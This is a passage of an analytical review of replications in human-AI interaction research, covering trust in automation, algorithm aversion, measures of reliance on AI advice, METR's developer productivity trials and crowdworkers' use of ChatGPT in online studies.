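Beliefs about AI can also change how people behave in a conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the person's initial position. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

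In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino proposes that people see little point in arguing with something they can't persuade, so they don't defend their own view, which makes them more open to the opposing one.

A demand effect is a poor explanation for this difference. Both groups discussed the same topics with a partner that was trying to change their minds, so the wish to please the researchers or to look consistent should have affected both about equally, and the two *D* terms in the equation above cancel. Each participant also saw only one label and had no obvious way to know that the study compared an AI with a person. To produce the result on purpose, participants would have had to guess that the researchers expected AI to be more persuasive, then hold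 back objections during the conversation and change their final answer.

It isn't a placebo effect on performance either, since nobody was trying to do a task better. The belief changed what people did, and it could do so just as easily outside a study. The role of arguing back is less certain. Tomaino's account describes random assignment of the label but not of how much people argued, and some participants may have stopped arguing because the AI had already convinced them. An experiment could test this by asking half the people in each group to write down their objections as they go. If Tomaino is right, the AI's advantage should be smaller among the people asked to do this.

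The effect of the label may not generalise to all conversations. Presenting the conspiracy chatbot as a human made no difference to how far beliefs fell. People may argue with anyone over a conspiracy theory they care about, but they have less reason to argue over when to exercise. The label's effect could also change over time, even if the original experiments were sound, because it depends on people thinking that an AI can't be persuaded to change its position.

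## Trust in machines and reliance on their advice

Psychologists and engineers studied trust in machines long before chatbots existed. One of their most cited findings comes from *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), in which six engineering students ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees counted towards the operator's score, colder milk was recirculated, and hotter milk burned and went to waste. Operators set the heater by hand, but could control the pumps themselves or leave them to an automatic controller. In some sessions, the pumps delivered the wrong flow or the display showed the wrong rate.

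Muir had borrowed a theory about couples, in which trust rests first on predictability (the partner behaves consistently), then on dependability (you can count on them) and finally on faith (they will cope with whatever comes). After each session the operators rated the pumps on all three qualities and overall trust. The results showed the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at first, then dependability, then predictability.

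Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reprogrammed the plant and repeated the experiment in Japan with 12 male students. The analysis covers only nine of them, because the other three crashed the plant by letting the main vat run empty. This time dependability was the best predictor throughout.

| When operators gave their ratings | Variation in trust explained by predictability | By dependability | By faith |
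|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pumps | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| After running the plant without faults | 69% | 90% | 52% |

The published version, by Lee and colleagues (2021), is the only replication in FORRT's atlas entry for *Trust in automation. Part II*, where the outcome is "failed". (FORRT is an organisation that promotes open research.)

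### What differed between the two plants

Lee aimed for a direct replication, but much had changed in the three decades since the original study. A later experiment in the same thesis recruited only engineering students, as the original had, and half of them were women.

| | Original | First replication | Later replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Field of study | Engineering | Mixed | Engineering |
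| Bonus for good performance | Yes | No | No |
| Time with the pumps on automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Best predictor of trust, from first use to the end | Faith, then dependability, then predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, except for faith at the end of training |

Lee favors the explanation that people approach automation differently because they now live with it. The large difference in the use of the automatic pumps fits this idea, but it could also come from the missing bonus or from students who found manual control hard. Use also varied widely around the 64% average, with three of the nine operators using only the automatic pumps and three using only manual control. In the later replication, dependability still came first even though people used the automatic pumps much less, so heavy use of automation is probably not the whole reason it came first.

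The replication also differed from the original in unintended ways. Lee had to choose a default pump rate from sample values in the original article, a small example of the wider complaint that researchers rarely share their materials. Lee used 20 litres a second, but a picture of the original display shows 80. Some of the Japanese students could not tell what kind of error the pumps were making, and Lee suspects that the larger numbers would have made the errors easier to see.

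I would put more weight on the sample sizes.

With nine people, the 45% for faith in the first row has a 95% interval from almost nothing to 85%. The 90% for dependability has a 95% interval from 59% to 98%. The original study had only six people, so its intervals were wider. Lee calculated that ten operators would give more than 80% power to detect a link between faith and trust, if the link was as strong as first reported. But the disputed claim is that faith predicts trust better than dependability does, which takes far more people to show than a link between faith and trust.

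The wording of the questions may also favour dependability. Operators rated dependability by answering "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" and overall trust by answering "To what extent do you trust the pump?" These are nearly the same question, so the answers would agree closely in almost any experiment. The faith question was different because it was about whether the pump could cope with other states in the future. Lee also translated the questions into Japanese, which may have made some of them more similar.

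The replication gives good reason to stop citing "faith first" as a fact about people, but only weak evidence that "dependability first" should replace it. Other findings from the original study replicated better. Errors in the display again lowered trust, although the effect of errors in the pumps was no longer significant.

Several later frameworks drew on the pasteuriser work, including John Lee and Katrina See's influential 2004 account of trust in automation. The failure weakens them only where they depend on the order in which trust develops. Designers who tell new users little about how a system performs, because they believe early trust is a matter of faith, have lost their main evidence for doing so. Other evidence supports the more general idea that people adjust their trust to how a machine behaves. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises earlier experiments in which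 trust rose after automation succeeded and fell more sharply after it failed.

### Profiles written by AI

Trust can also depend on what else people see at the same time. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments on whether people trust Airbnb hosts less when they believe an AI wrote the hosts' profiles. They did, but only when they thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. A study that showed participants only AI-written profiles and found no mistrust would therefore be consistent with the original finding.

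The record of replications is thin and may be wrong. FORRT's entry for *AI-Mediated Communication* lists one attempt, with a mixed outcome, from a collection of student projects. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023) describe the collection in *Eleven years of student replication projects*. It contains 176 replications from a graduate methods course, of which they judged 49% successful. Where they could compare effect sizes, 46% of the new estimates fell within the range predicted from the original result, compared with an expected 95%.

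FORRT quotes only one sentence from the student report, which says that "accuracy" was very close to the original figure. But Jakesch and colleagues were studying trustworthiness. Accuracy is the natural measure of whether readers can tell AI-written profiles from human ones, so FORRT may have filed the entry under the wrong paper. Until someone checks the student report, the "mixed" label shouldn't count for or against the finding about trust.

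### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

Two well-known papers appear to contradict each other about whether people want advice from an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five studies in which people made forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were. All participants then chose whether the model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it forecast more accurately than the human.

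Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. Everyone got the same advice, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

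$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, reads advice of 80 and settles on 74 has moved 40% of the way to the advice, which is a weight of advice of 0.4. Participants gave more weight to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm.

The most important difference is probably feedback. Participants in the 2015 studies could see the model's mistakes, while those in the 2019 experiments could not tell whether the advice was good. The alternative to the algorithm also differed. In some of the 2015 studies it was the participant's own forecast, and people tend to think well of their own judgement. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than another person's. It was also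 weaker among professional forecasters.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Choosing who decides your bonus is all or nothing, but a person can give some weight to an algorithm's advice and still refuse to let it make the decision, so both results could be true of the same people at the same time.

Conceptual replications support the feedback explanation, with one complication. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) did not find that people generally used human advice more than automated advice. After a piece of bad advice, however, people reduced their use of the automated adviser more than their use of the human one. This reproduces the core of the 2015 claim, but not the general dislike of algorithms that people often read into it.

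*Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) largely reproduced the preference for algorithmic advice in five experiments. The preference persisted when participants saw a summary of the algorithm's errors, but declined when they saw the errors in more detail. Watching an algorithm make mistakes may therefore deter people more than knowing that it makes them.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a series of 14 images with labels from a supposed AI. Most saw a single mistake, which was either serious or minor and came first, last or at a random point. Trust depended on the timing and severity of the mistake as well as on the AI's accuracy. A replication that matched the original AI's accuracy but moved its one error from the beginning to the end might therefore get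 a different result. The study had 16 conditions with only about 23 people in each, so the size of any particular difference is uncertain.

### Ten decisions, two scores

Some disagreements between studies come from how researchers measure reliance. Two measures are common. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person changes to its answer.

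Suppose someone makes ten yes-or-no decisions, answering once alone and again after seeing the AI's suggestion.

| Decisions | First answer | Final answer | Matches the AI? | Switched to the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Same as the AI's | Unchanged | Yes | Does not apply |
| 8 | Different | Changed to the AI's | Yes | Yes |
| 9 and 10 | Different | Unchanged | No | No |

The agreement rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%, which looks like heavy reliance. The switch rate is 1 out of 3, or 33%, which looks like a person who mostly ignores the AI. If *m* is the share of first answers that already match the AI's and *s* is the switch rate, then the agreement rate *a* is

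$$a = m + (1 - m)s$$

as long as nobody abandons an answer that the AI supports. A person whose first answers match 80% of the time and who never changes their mind also has an agreement rate of 80%, although the AI had no influence on them.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) asked 298 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. The agreement rate averaged 73% and the switch rate 35%. Together, these averages suggest that about 59% of first answers already matched the AI's.

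Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort images, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice from a simulated AI. The agreement rate was 77%, close to the rate for the student predictions, but the switch rate, at 61%, was far higher. Whether the people sorting images relied on the AI more than the other group did therefore depends on which rate is used to measure reliance.

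Part of that 61% is noise, because people forget or reconsider between sessions. The published counts allow a rough check. Participants whose first answer already agreed with the AI's later advice still gave the opposite answer in the second session 11.5% of the time, and the advice can't have persuaded them to do so. Some of the apparent switches towards the AI must be the same kind of inconsistency, so a switch rate from answers given days apart is not comparable with one from answers given seconds apart.

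### What people report and what they do

Studies can also disagree because some measure trust with questionnaires and others record decisions. In the student predictions, reported trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with both agreement and switching, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in each. People who said they knew little about universities reported less trust in the AI, but they followed its advice about as often as everyone else. A study would therefore have found an effect of knowledge if it used only the questionnaire, but not if it recorded only decisions. Scharowski's dissertation on trust in AI likewise treats trust and reliance as separate and needing different measures.

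The correlation with trust was somewhat higher among the people sorting images, at 0.37 for agreement and 0.43 for switching. But the studies used different tasks and also measured trust differently, Peters and Scharlau with a single question and Spillner and colleagues with a longer questionnaire.

The image experiment also tested how trust changes when an AI gets worse. The AI's advice was correct about 90% of the time at first, fell to 75%, 60% and 45% over three blocks of images, and then recovered. In the abstract, Peters and Scharlau report that trust rose and distrust fell after the decline, but in the results and conclusion they report the reverse. Read literally, the printed coefficients fit the abstract, because the comparison of the rating after the worst block with the two earlier ratings is positive for trust and negative for distrust. The data are public, so anyone could check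 which account is right by averaging the ratings. Until someone does, the experiment is not reliable evidence that trust rises when an AI gets worse.

In Peters and Scharlau's study, participants' performance fell while the AI's advice was poor and returned to its earlier level once the advice recovered, so the period of bad advice did not make people stop using the AI. This is not strong evidence against algorithm aversion, because they did not check whether participants could recognise bad advice. Telling participants to stay sceptical and review each suggestion did not improve their performance.

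### Asking for an answer first

To measure a switch rate, researchers must ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, and asking first may change how participants use it. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some experiments show the AI's suggestion immediately while others ask for an answer first, and the effect of this difference isn't entirely clear.

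It was reasonable to expect that answering first would help, because people have to think about a case to commit to an answer. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this procedure reduced over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. In another experiment, veterinary radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI.

Spillner and colleagues randomly assigned participants to the two procedures and found the opposite. Asking for a first answer increased the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 58% (*p* = .001). They suggest that people who had already thought hard about a case were more open to a second opinion. The result is statistically clear, but all participants saw the same 15 students, and the AI was wrong about only four of them. If something about those four cases made people doubt their first answers, other cases might have given a different result.

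This was a conceptual replication, with a different task, different participants and advice from an invented AI in an imaginary job, so it doesn't show that the 2021 result was wrong. But it shows that the benefit of answering first may not carry over to a new setting, and that measuring switching may itself alter participants' reliance.

Spillner and colleagues found that having people answer before they saw the AI's advice had no overall effect on reported trust. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), which compared other ways of dividing a fact-checking task into steps, also found no significant effect on trust questionnaires. Spillner and colleagues did find a difference in the effect of explanations. Among people who answered first, those who saw the AI's reasons reported slightly more trust than those who did not (3.34 against 3.20 on a five-point scale). Among people who saw the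 advice at once, those who saw reasons reported slightly less (3.09 against 3.25). Two teams testing the same explanations with different procedures could therefore publish opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Results conflict on whether explanations help people reject bad advice, although they should help by giving people something to check. In the student prediction task, highlighting the three facts that best supported the AI's answer had no significant effect on over-reliance. However, the explanations came from fixed rules rather than a working model, so they couldn't reveal a real system's typical weaknesses.

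*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggests a reason for the conflict. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, as a line drawn through a maze does. A list of important factors often doesn't make checking that much easier, because the reader still has to work out whether those factors justify the answer.

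The more recent *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) concludes that some explanations can increase over-reliance. Analogies and conversational explanations may give people an illusion of understanding, which leads them to accept advice they should have questioned. This evidence comes from a series of experiments by He and colleagues, not from a pooled estimate of the whole literature. It is still consistent with the idea that explanations help by making advice easier to check, because a satisfying explanation may discourage people from checking at all.

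The dispute is partly about the word "explanation", which covers a highlighted table, a marked route, an analogy and a conversation. If a study tests a different kind of explanation and fails to reproduce a benefit, that is little evidence about whether the first result was sound.

### People and AI together

Researchers in this area hope that a person and an AI will catch each other's mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, compared human-AI combinations with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combinations did worse by *g* = 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), although they did better than people alone.

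The effect varied widely across experiments. If the 106 experiments counted about equally and most of the uncertainty came from real differences between them, the interval implies a τ of roughly 0.8, several times the values that Holzmeister and colleagues found for changes of population or procedure in psychology. With that much variation, the combination would outperform both the human alone and the AI alone in almost four settings out of ten, despite the negative average, so a single new experiment in which people and AI did well together would not contradict the meta-analysis.

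Combinations of people and AI tended to lose on decision-making tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. In the student predictions, for example, people were right 67% of the time on their own and 73% after seeing the AI's advice, which was exactly the accuracy of the AI alone.

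The comparison is also demanding. When people and AI are about equally good, the higher of their two measured scores tends to be the one that benefited from luck, so using it as the benchmark makes the combination look slightly worse than it is.

Most experiments in the meta-analysis used systems that classified or predicted one thing, and its search ended only a few months after GPT-4 appeared, so the average of −0.23 is not a forecast for people who work with current models. The pattern by relative skill may hold for longer than the average. It is consistent with the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which people using the models did far worse than the models alone. If the pattern does hold, better models will make it harder for a person to improve on the AI's decisions.

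## Software developers working with and without AI

In most experiments on people working with AI, the researchers choose the task, but METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, let participants bring their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had more than a million lines of code.

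Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it wasn't, they had to avoid generative AI, although METR still allowed search engines, which sometimes use AI. Developers reported their own working times, and most recorded their screens.

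Because the coin flip applied to jobs and not to people, every developer worked under both conditions, and a slow programmer could not make one condition look worse than the other. Developers also had to define each job before the flip. This matters because AI tends to produce longer code, so a study that counts lines of code can report a gain when nobody has finished anything sooner. METR measured the change in working time:

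$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

A negative *S* means that AI saved time. Developers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without, and *S* was +19%, with an interval from +2% to +39%. In other words, they were slower with AI. (The raw averages differ by 34%, but the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts, and METR's analysis adjusts for this.)

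The developers thought AI made them faster. Before the trial they forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. At the measured slowdown, a job that takes 60 minutes without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, compared with 48 minutes by the developers' estimate after the trial. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively. As in the sham-AI experiments, expectations of help from AI were a poor guide to performance, although this trial used real AI.

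Screen recordings suggest that the extra time with AI went into writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, although developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said they used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, which is a kind of demand effect, but the slowdown was similar among those who reported normal use. Becker and colleagues think the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown, and they warn against applying the result to programmers in general or to later models.

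### The second trial

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and the trial covered a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results that February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, along with their reasons for distrusting them.

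| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in working time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

The two groups in the second trial completed more than 800 tasks in total. For returning developers, the estimated effect of AI went from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second. METR describes the second result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) seems to make this mistake, as it reports that the estimate for these developers was essentially unchanged.

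The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* makes a different mistake, reporting that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to take part. Many did refuse, but 57 took part. Those 57 and the work they submitted may not be typical.

### How dependence on AI distorts the comparison

Developers who join METR's trial agree to do about half of the submitted work without AI. In early 2025 this was a minor drawback for most of them. By autumn, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete a whole programming task from an instruction, and more of them told METR that they did not want to work without AI. The developers who expect the most from AI are therefore the most likely not to take part.

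Developers who join still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they held some back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The study therefore loses some of the tasks most likely to show a large benefit from AI before they can be randomly assigned.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six are small changes to familiar code, where AI gets slightly in the way, and four are long, routine jobs that AI does well.

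| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten (six at 2 hours or 2.2 with AI, four at 5 hours or 2 with AI) | 32 | 21.2 | −34% |
| The six small ones and one long one | 17 | 15.2 | −11% |
| The six small ones only | 12 | 13.2 | +10% |

AI cuts this developer's total work by a third. If the developer submits only the small tasks, even a perfectly run trial will show a 10% slowdown from AI. Adding more participants wouldn't correct this, because every developer who chose tasks this way would add the same error.

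Refusals have a similar effect. If AI saves half of all developers 40% of their time and saves the other half nothing, the average saving is 20%. If three-fifths of the developers who benefit then decline to take part, the average among those who remain is about 11%.

Refusing to join and holding back tasks both happen before random assignment, so the comparison is still fair for the work that developers submitted, but it doesn't generalise to their ordinary work. Unfinished tasks are a worse problem because they make the two conditions differ. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest jobs, the times recorded without AI will be misleadingly short. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, which could bias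 the estimate in either direction.

For these reasons METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time AI saved. This depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will speed up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can, since its participants were wrong even about whether AI helped them on average. If developers are equally bad at judging individual tasks, the tasks they hold back might be no better suited to AI than the rest, and the bias would be small.

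*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the second trial, suggests that developers can partly predict where AI will save them time. AI saved about 6% of the time across the whole sample, with savings of 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. When the author reweighted the data to account for tasks that developers did not submit and AI enthusiasts who did not take part, the saving rose to about 20%. That estimate deliberately uses assumptions that favour AI and is not the author's best guess, but it indicates how much selection could matter. Reweighting cannot recover the effect on kinds of task that nobody submitted.

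### Better tools or different participants

Neither of the new estimates is distinguishable from zero, but both differ from the first trial's result. The difference has a *z* of about 2.3 for returning developers and about 2.1 for new developers, treating the published ranges as 95% intervals and comparing the logarithms of the time ratios. Both values are past the usual significance threshold, so chance alone is not a good explanation for the change. The two new estimates differ from each other by a *z* of only 1.0, so there is little reason to think that returning developers gained more than new ones.

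Selection doesn't explain the change well either. If METR is right about the direction of the selection bias, it made AI look less useful in the second trial, yet AI looked more useful than in the first. AI probably did become more helpful to developers of this kind during 2025, but we can't tell precisely how much from the trial.

That still leaves open how much of the change came from better tools and how much from changes in the developers. The agents of late 2025 could do much more than the editor and models of the first trial. But the returning developers had also had months of practice with AI, and they may have become less fluent at working without it. One compared going back to the old way with walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. *S* is a ratio, so it falls if people get faster with AI and also if they get slower without it. Some of the 18% may therefore come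 from lost fluency rather than better tools.

The returning group also differs from the original group because six of the 16 developers did not return. METR has published the data from both trials, so anyone could recalculate the early result for just the ten who returned, which would remove the change in membership as an explanation. Separating the effect of the tools from that of the developers would take a trial that randomly assigned tasks to no AI, the tools of early 2025 or current tools. Such a trial is possible only while the old models are still available.

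The quantity being measured may also have changed. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day. If AI halves the time for code, that work takes six hours, a saving of 25%. But the engineer may respond by writing eight pieces of code. This new workload still takes eight hours with AI but would take 12 without it, a saving of 33%, even though AI halves coding time in both calculations. Some developers in the second trial said they attempted different kinds of task now that they had agents. That would increase the measured saving, while holding tasks back would reduce it.

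The second trial tested newer tools on a partly different group of people, so it is not a failed replication of the first. The first trial's paper had also said that future models might well speed developers up. The slowdown of early 2025 did not generalise to late 2025, but whether it was an accurate estimate for its own time remains untested. Because the first trial had 16 developers and an interval that started at +2%, a second trial in the same months would have been valuable.

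### Recruiting people to work without AI

By the start of December 2026, METR's published list of research contained no further trial of developers with and without AI. Its later work measures other things. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce that AI at least doubles their research output, but this depends on economic assumptions that some of his colleagues reject. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)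 concerns the pace of a whole company's research. None of these results can replace a randomised comparison with people working without AI.

That comparison is getting harder to arrange in other fields too. For *RCTS & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had studied how AI affects human performance, on subjects from biology to cybersecurity. The interviewees described control groups that could easily get AI on their own, and a baseline that kept changing as AI became part of ordinary work. The medical experiment by Bean and colleagues would have the same weakness if someone repeated it now, because some people in a control group left to their usual sources would open a chatbot. Forbidding chatbots would keep the two groups distinct, but the control group would no longer represent what people do at home.

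So the people who depend most on a technology are the hardest to test it on. Researchers can try to pay them enough to go without it. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries, but it suggests a long trial would be expensive. METR's decision to cut pay by two-thirds may have caused some of the reluctance in the second trial. METR believes higher expectations of AI mattered more, but since pay and tools changed together, the trial can't show how many developers would have accepted the original rate.

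METR has considered several other designs. A short, well-paid trial would be less of a burden on participants. Assigning each person to use AI for all tasks or for none would remove much of the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would make joining even less attractive to anyone who relies on AI. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from choosing which tasks to include, but the work studied would not be their own.

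METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared people using two different AI models on a fixed task. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI, METR didn't have to persuade anyone to work without one, but the 1.8 figure measures only the advantage of one model over the other. To estimate the benefit of having AI at all, METR would also need to compare people using Opus 4.6 with people working alone on the same task, which would again require finding people willing to work alone.

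## Crowdworkers and their use of AI

Most researchers who study AI persuasion, trust or reliance recruit crowdworkers, people who sign up with an online platform and get paid to complete many short studies. Bean and colleagues, for example, recruited participants for their medical experiment on Prolific, a platform built for academic research. Researchers who recruit this way never see their participants, whereas METR could record its developers' screens.

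*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 88 American workers on Prolific, and 54% said crowdwork was their main source of income. People who earn their living this way have a reason to finish tasks quickly, and since late 2022 they have been able to use chatbots to do so. If a chatbot supplies the answers, the experiment no longer measures an effect on a person.

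### Matching chat histories to study records

Researchers used to estimate AI use by asking workers or by looking for signs of AI in their text. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) read workers' chats with AI instead. Earlier in the year, 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated their chat histories to an unrelated study. In the summer, the researchers asked the same people for Prolific's record of every study they had taken, with start and finish times. They received 425 records, 408 of them usable.

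The matched records cover 712,930 submissions (each one person's attempt at one study) between December 2022 and February 2026. In 12,564 of them (1.76%), the worker messaged ChatGPT between starting and finishing. An AI model classified those exchanges and identified 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% interval 0.72% to 1.32%), in which ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer the study required.

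The model agreed with the lead author on 88 of the 100 submissions both judged. Errors on that scale can't change the main result much, because the rate would be only 1.76% even if every overlapping chat had been about the study. They matter more for the finding that 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for an answer at least once, because each worker made about 1,750 submissions on average and one misjudged chat is enough to put a person in that group. Only 13.5% of the workers had help with at least 2% of their submissions.

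Twenty-one workers, 5% of the sample, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without these workers, the rate of assisted submissions falls to 0.40%. Most workers who got help seem to have wanted it for particular questions, since 40% of the assisted submissions contained a single exchange with ChatGPT. About half involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed formats, and more than half involved opinions or personal matters, where a chatbot has no way to determine the right answer.

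Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 in which the chat showed an instruction not to use AI. They approved unassisted submissions at nearly the same rate, 99.7%, so workers who used AI had almost no risk of losing pay. Researchers may still have noticed the AI use, since they can pay a worker and drop the answers from the analysis.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without selecting them for AI use. About 500 answered a direct question, and 11% said they had used AI to help with a study. The others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true of them. Adding a statement about AI use to a list raises the average count by the share of people it applies to, so researchers can estimate that share without anyone having to admit to AI use individually. This method gave an estimate of 14%, which was not significantly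 different from the result of the direct question.

Both figures seem low compared with the 68%. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had used it for a study at least once, they alone would make up 43% of all the workers surveyed. Some people may have forgotten a single use two years ago, and the donors may have had more opportunities because they had taken so many studies. Either way, asking people whether they have ever used AI is probably a poor way to measure its use.

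### What the histories leave out

People who use AI a lot may have refused to share their records. Of 2,884 workers who met the criteria for the original chat study, only 408, about one in seven, were included in the analysis. The 342 people who donated chats but did not supply Prolific records used ChatGPT about as often as those who supplied both, which is reassuring, but this comparison leaves out the roughly 2,100 who never donated a chat history. If everyone missing from the analysis had help five times as often as the 408, the overall rate would be about 4.4%.

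The data also exclude other chatbots, although 76.5% of the donors used at least one of them more than once a month. If these chatbots supplied as many answers as ChatGPT did, the rate would double to 2%. Restricting the sample to weekly ChatGPT users raises the rate, because heavier users were more likely to get help.

The method is also poor at detecting AI agents, programs that can operate a web browser and complete a whole survey unattended. An agent from another company would leave no trace in a ChatGPT history, and someone who runs several accounts with agents is unlikely to volunteer personal records. All the data also come from Prolific, one of the better platforms. The 1% is therefore a good estimate of ChatGPT use among ordinary Prolific workers, but not of AI use in online research in general.

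### Why earlier estimates were higher

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers' summaries came from AI, depending on how certain the classifier had to be. With only 46 summaries, even the lower estimate has an interval from 20% to 45%. But Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023) gave the same task to 168 workers on Prolific and again estimated that about a third of the summaries came from AI.

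Two later studies looked at how people typed. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded participants' keystrokes and checked whether they could have typed their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave people on two platforms the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy, and flagged anyone who repeatedly copied and pasted or admitted using AI.

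| Source | Platform | Task | Evidence of AI use | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | MTurk | Summarising a medical abstract | Classifier | 33% to 46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | Prolific | The same | Classifier | About a third of summaries |
| Asher and colleagues, mid-2025 | Prolific | Three studies with written answers | Keystrokes | About 9% of participants |
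| Xu and Malkin, mid-2025 | Prolific | Drone survey | Pasting and self-report | 8% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin, mid-2025 | MTurk | Drone survey | Pasting and self-report | 84% of participants |
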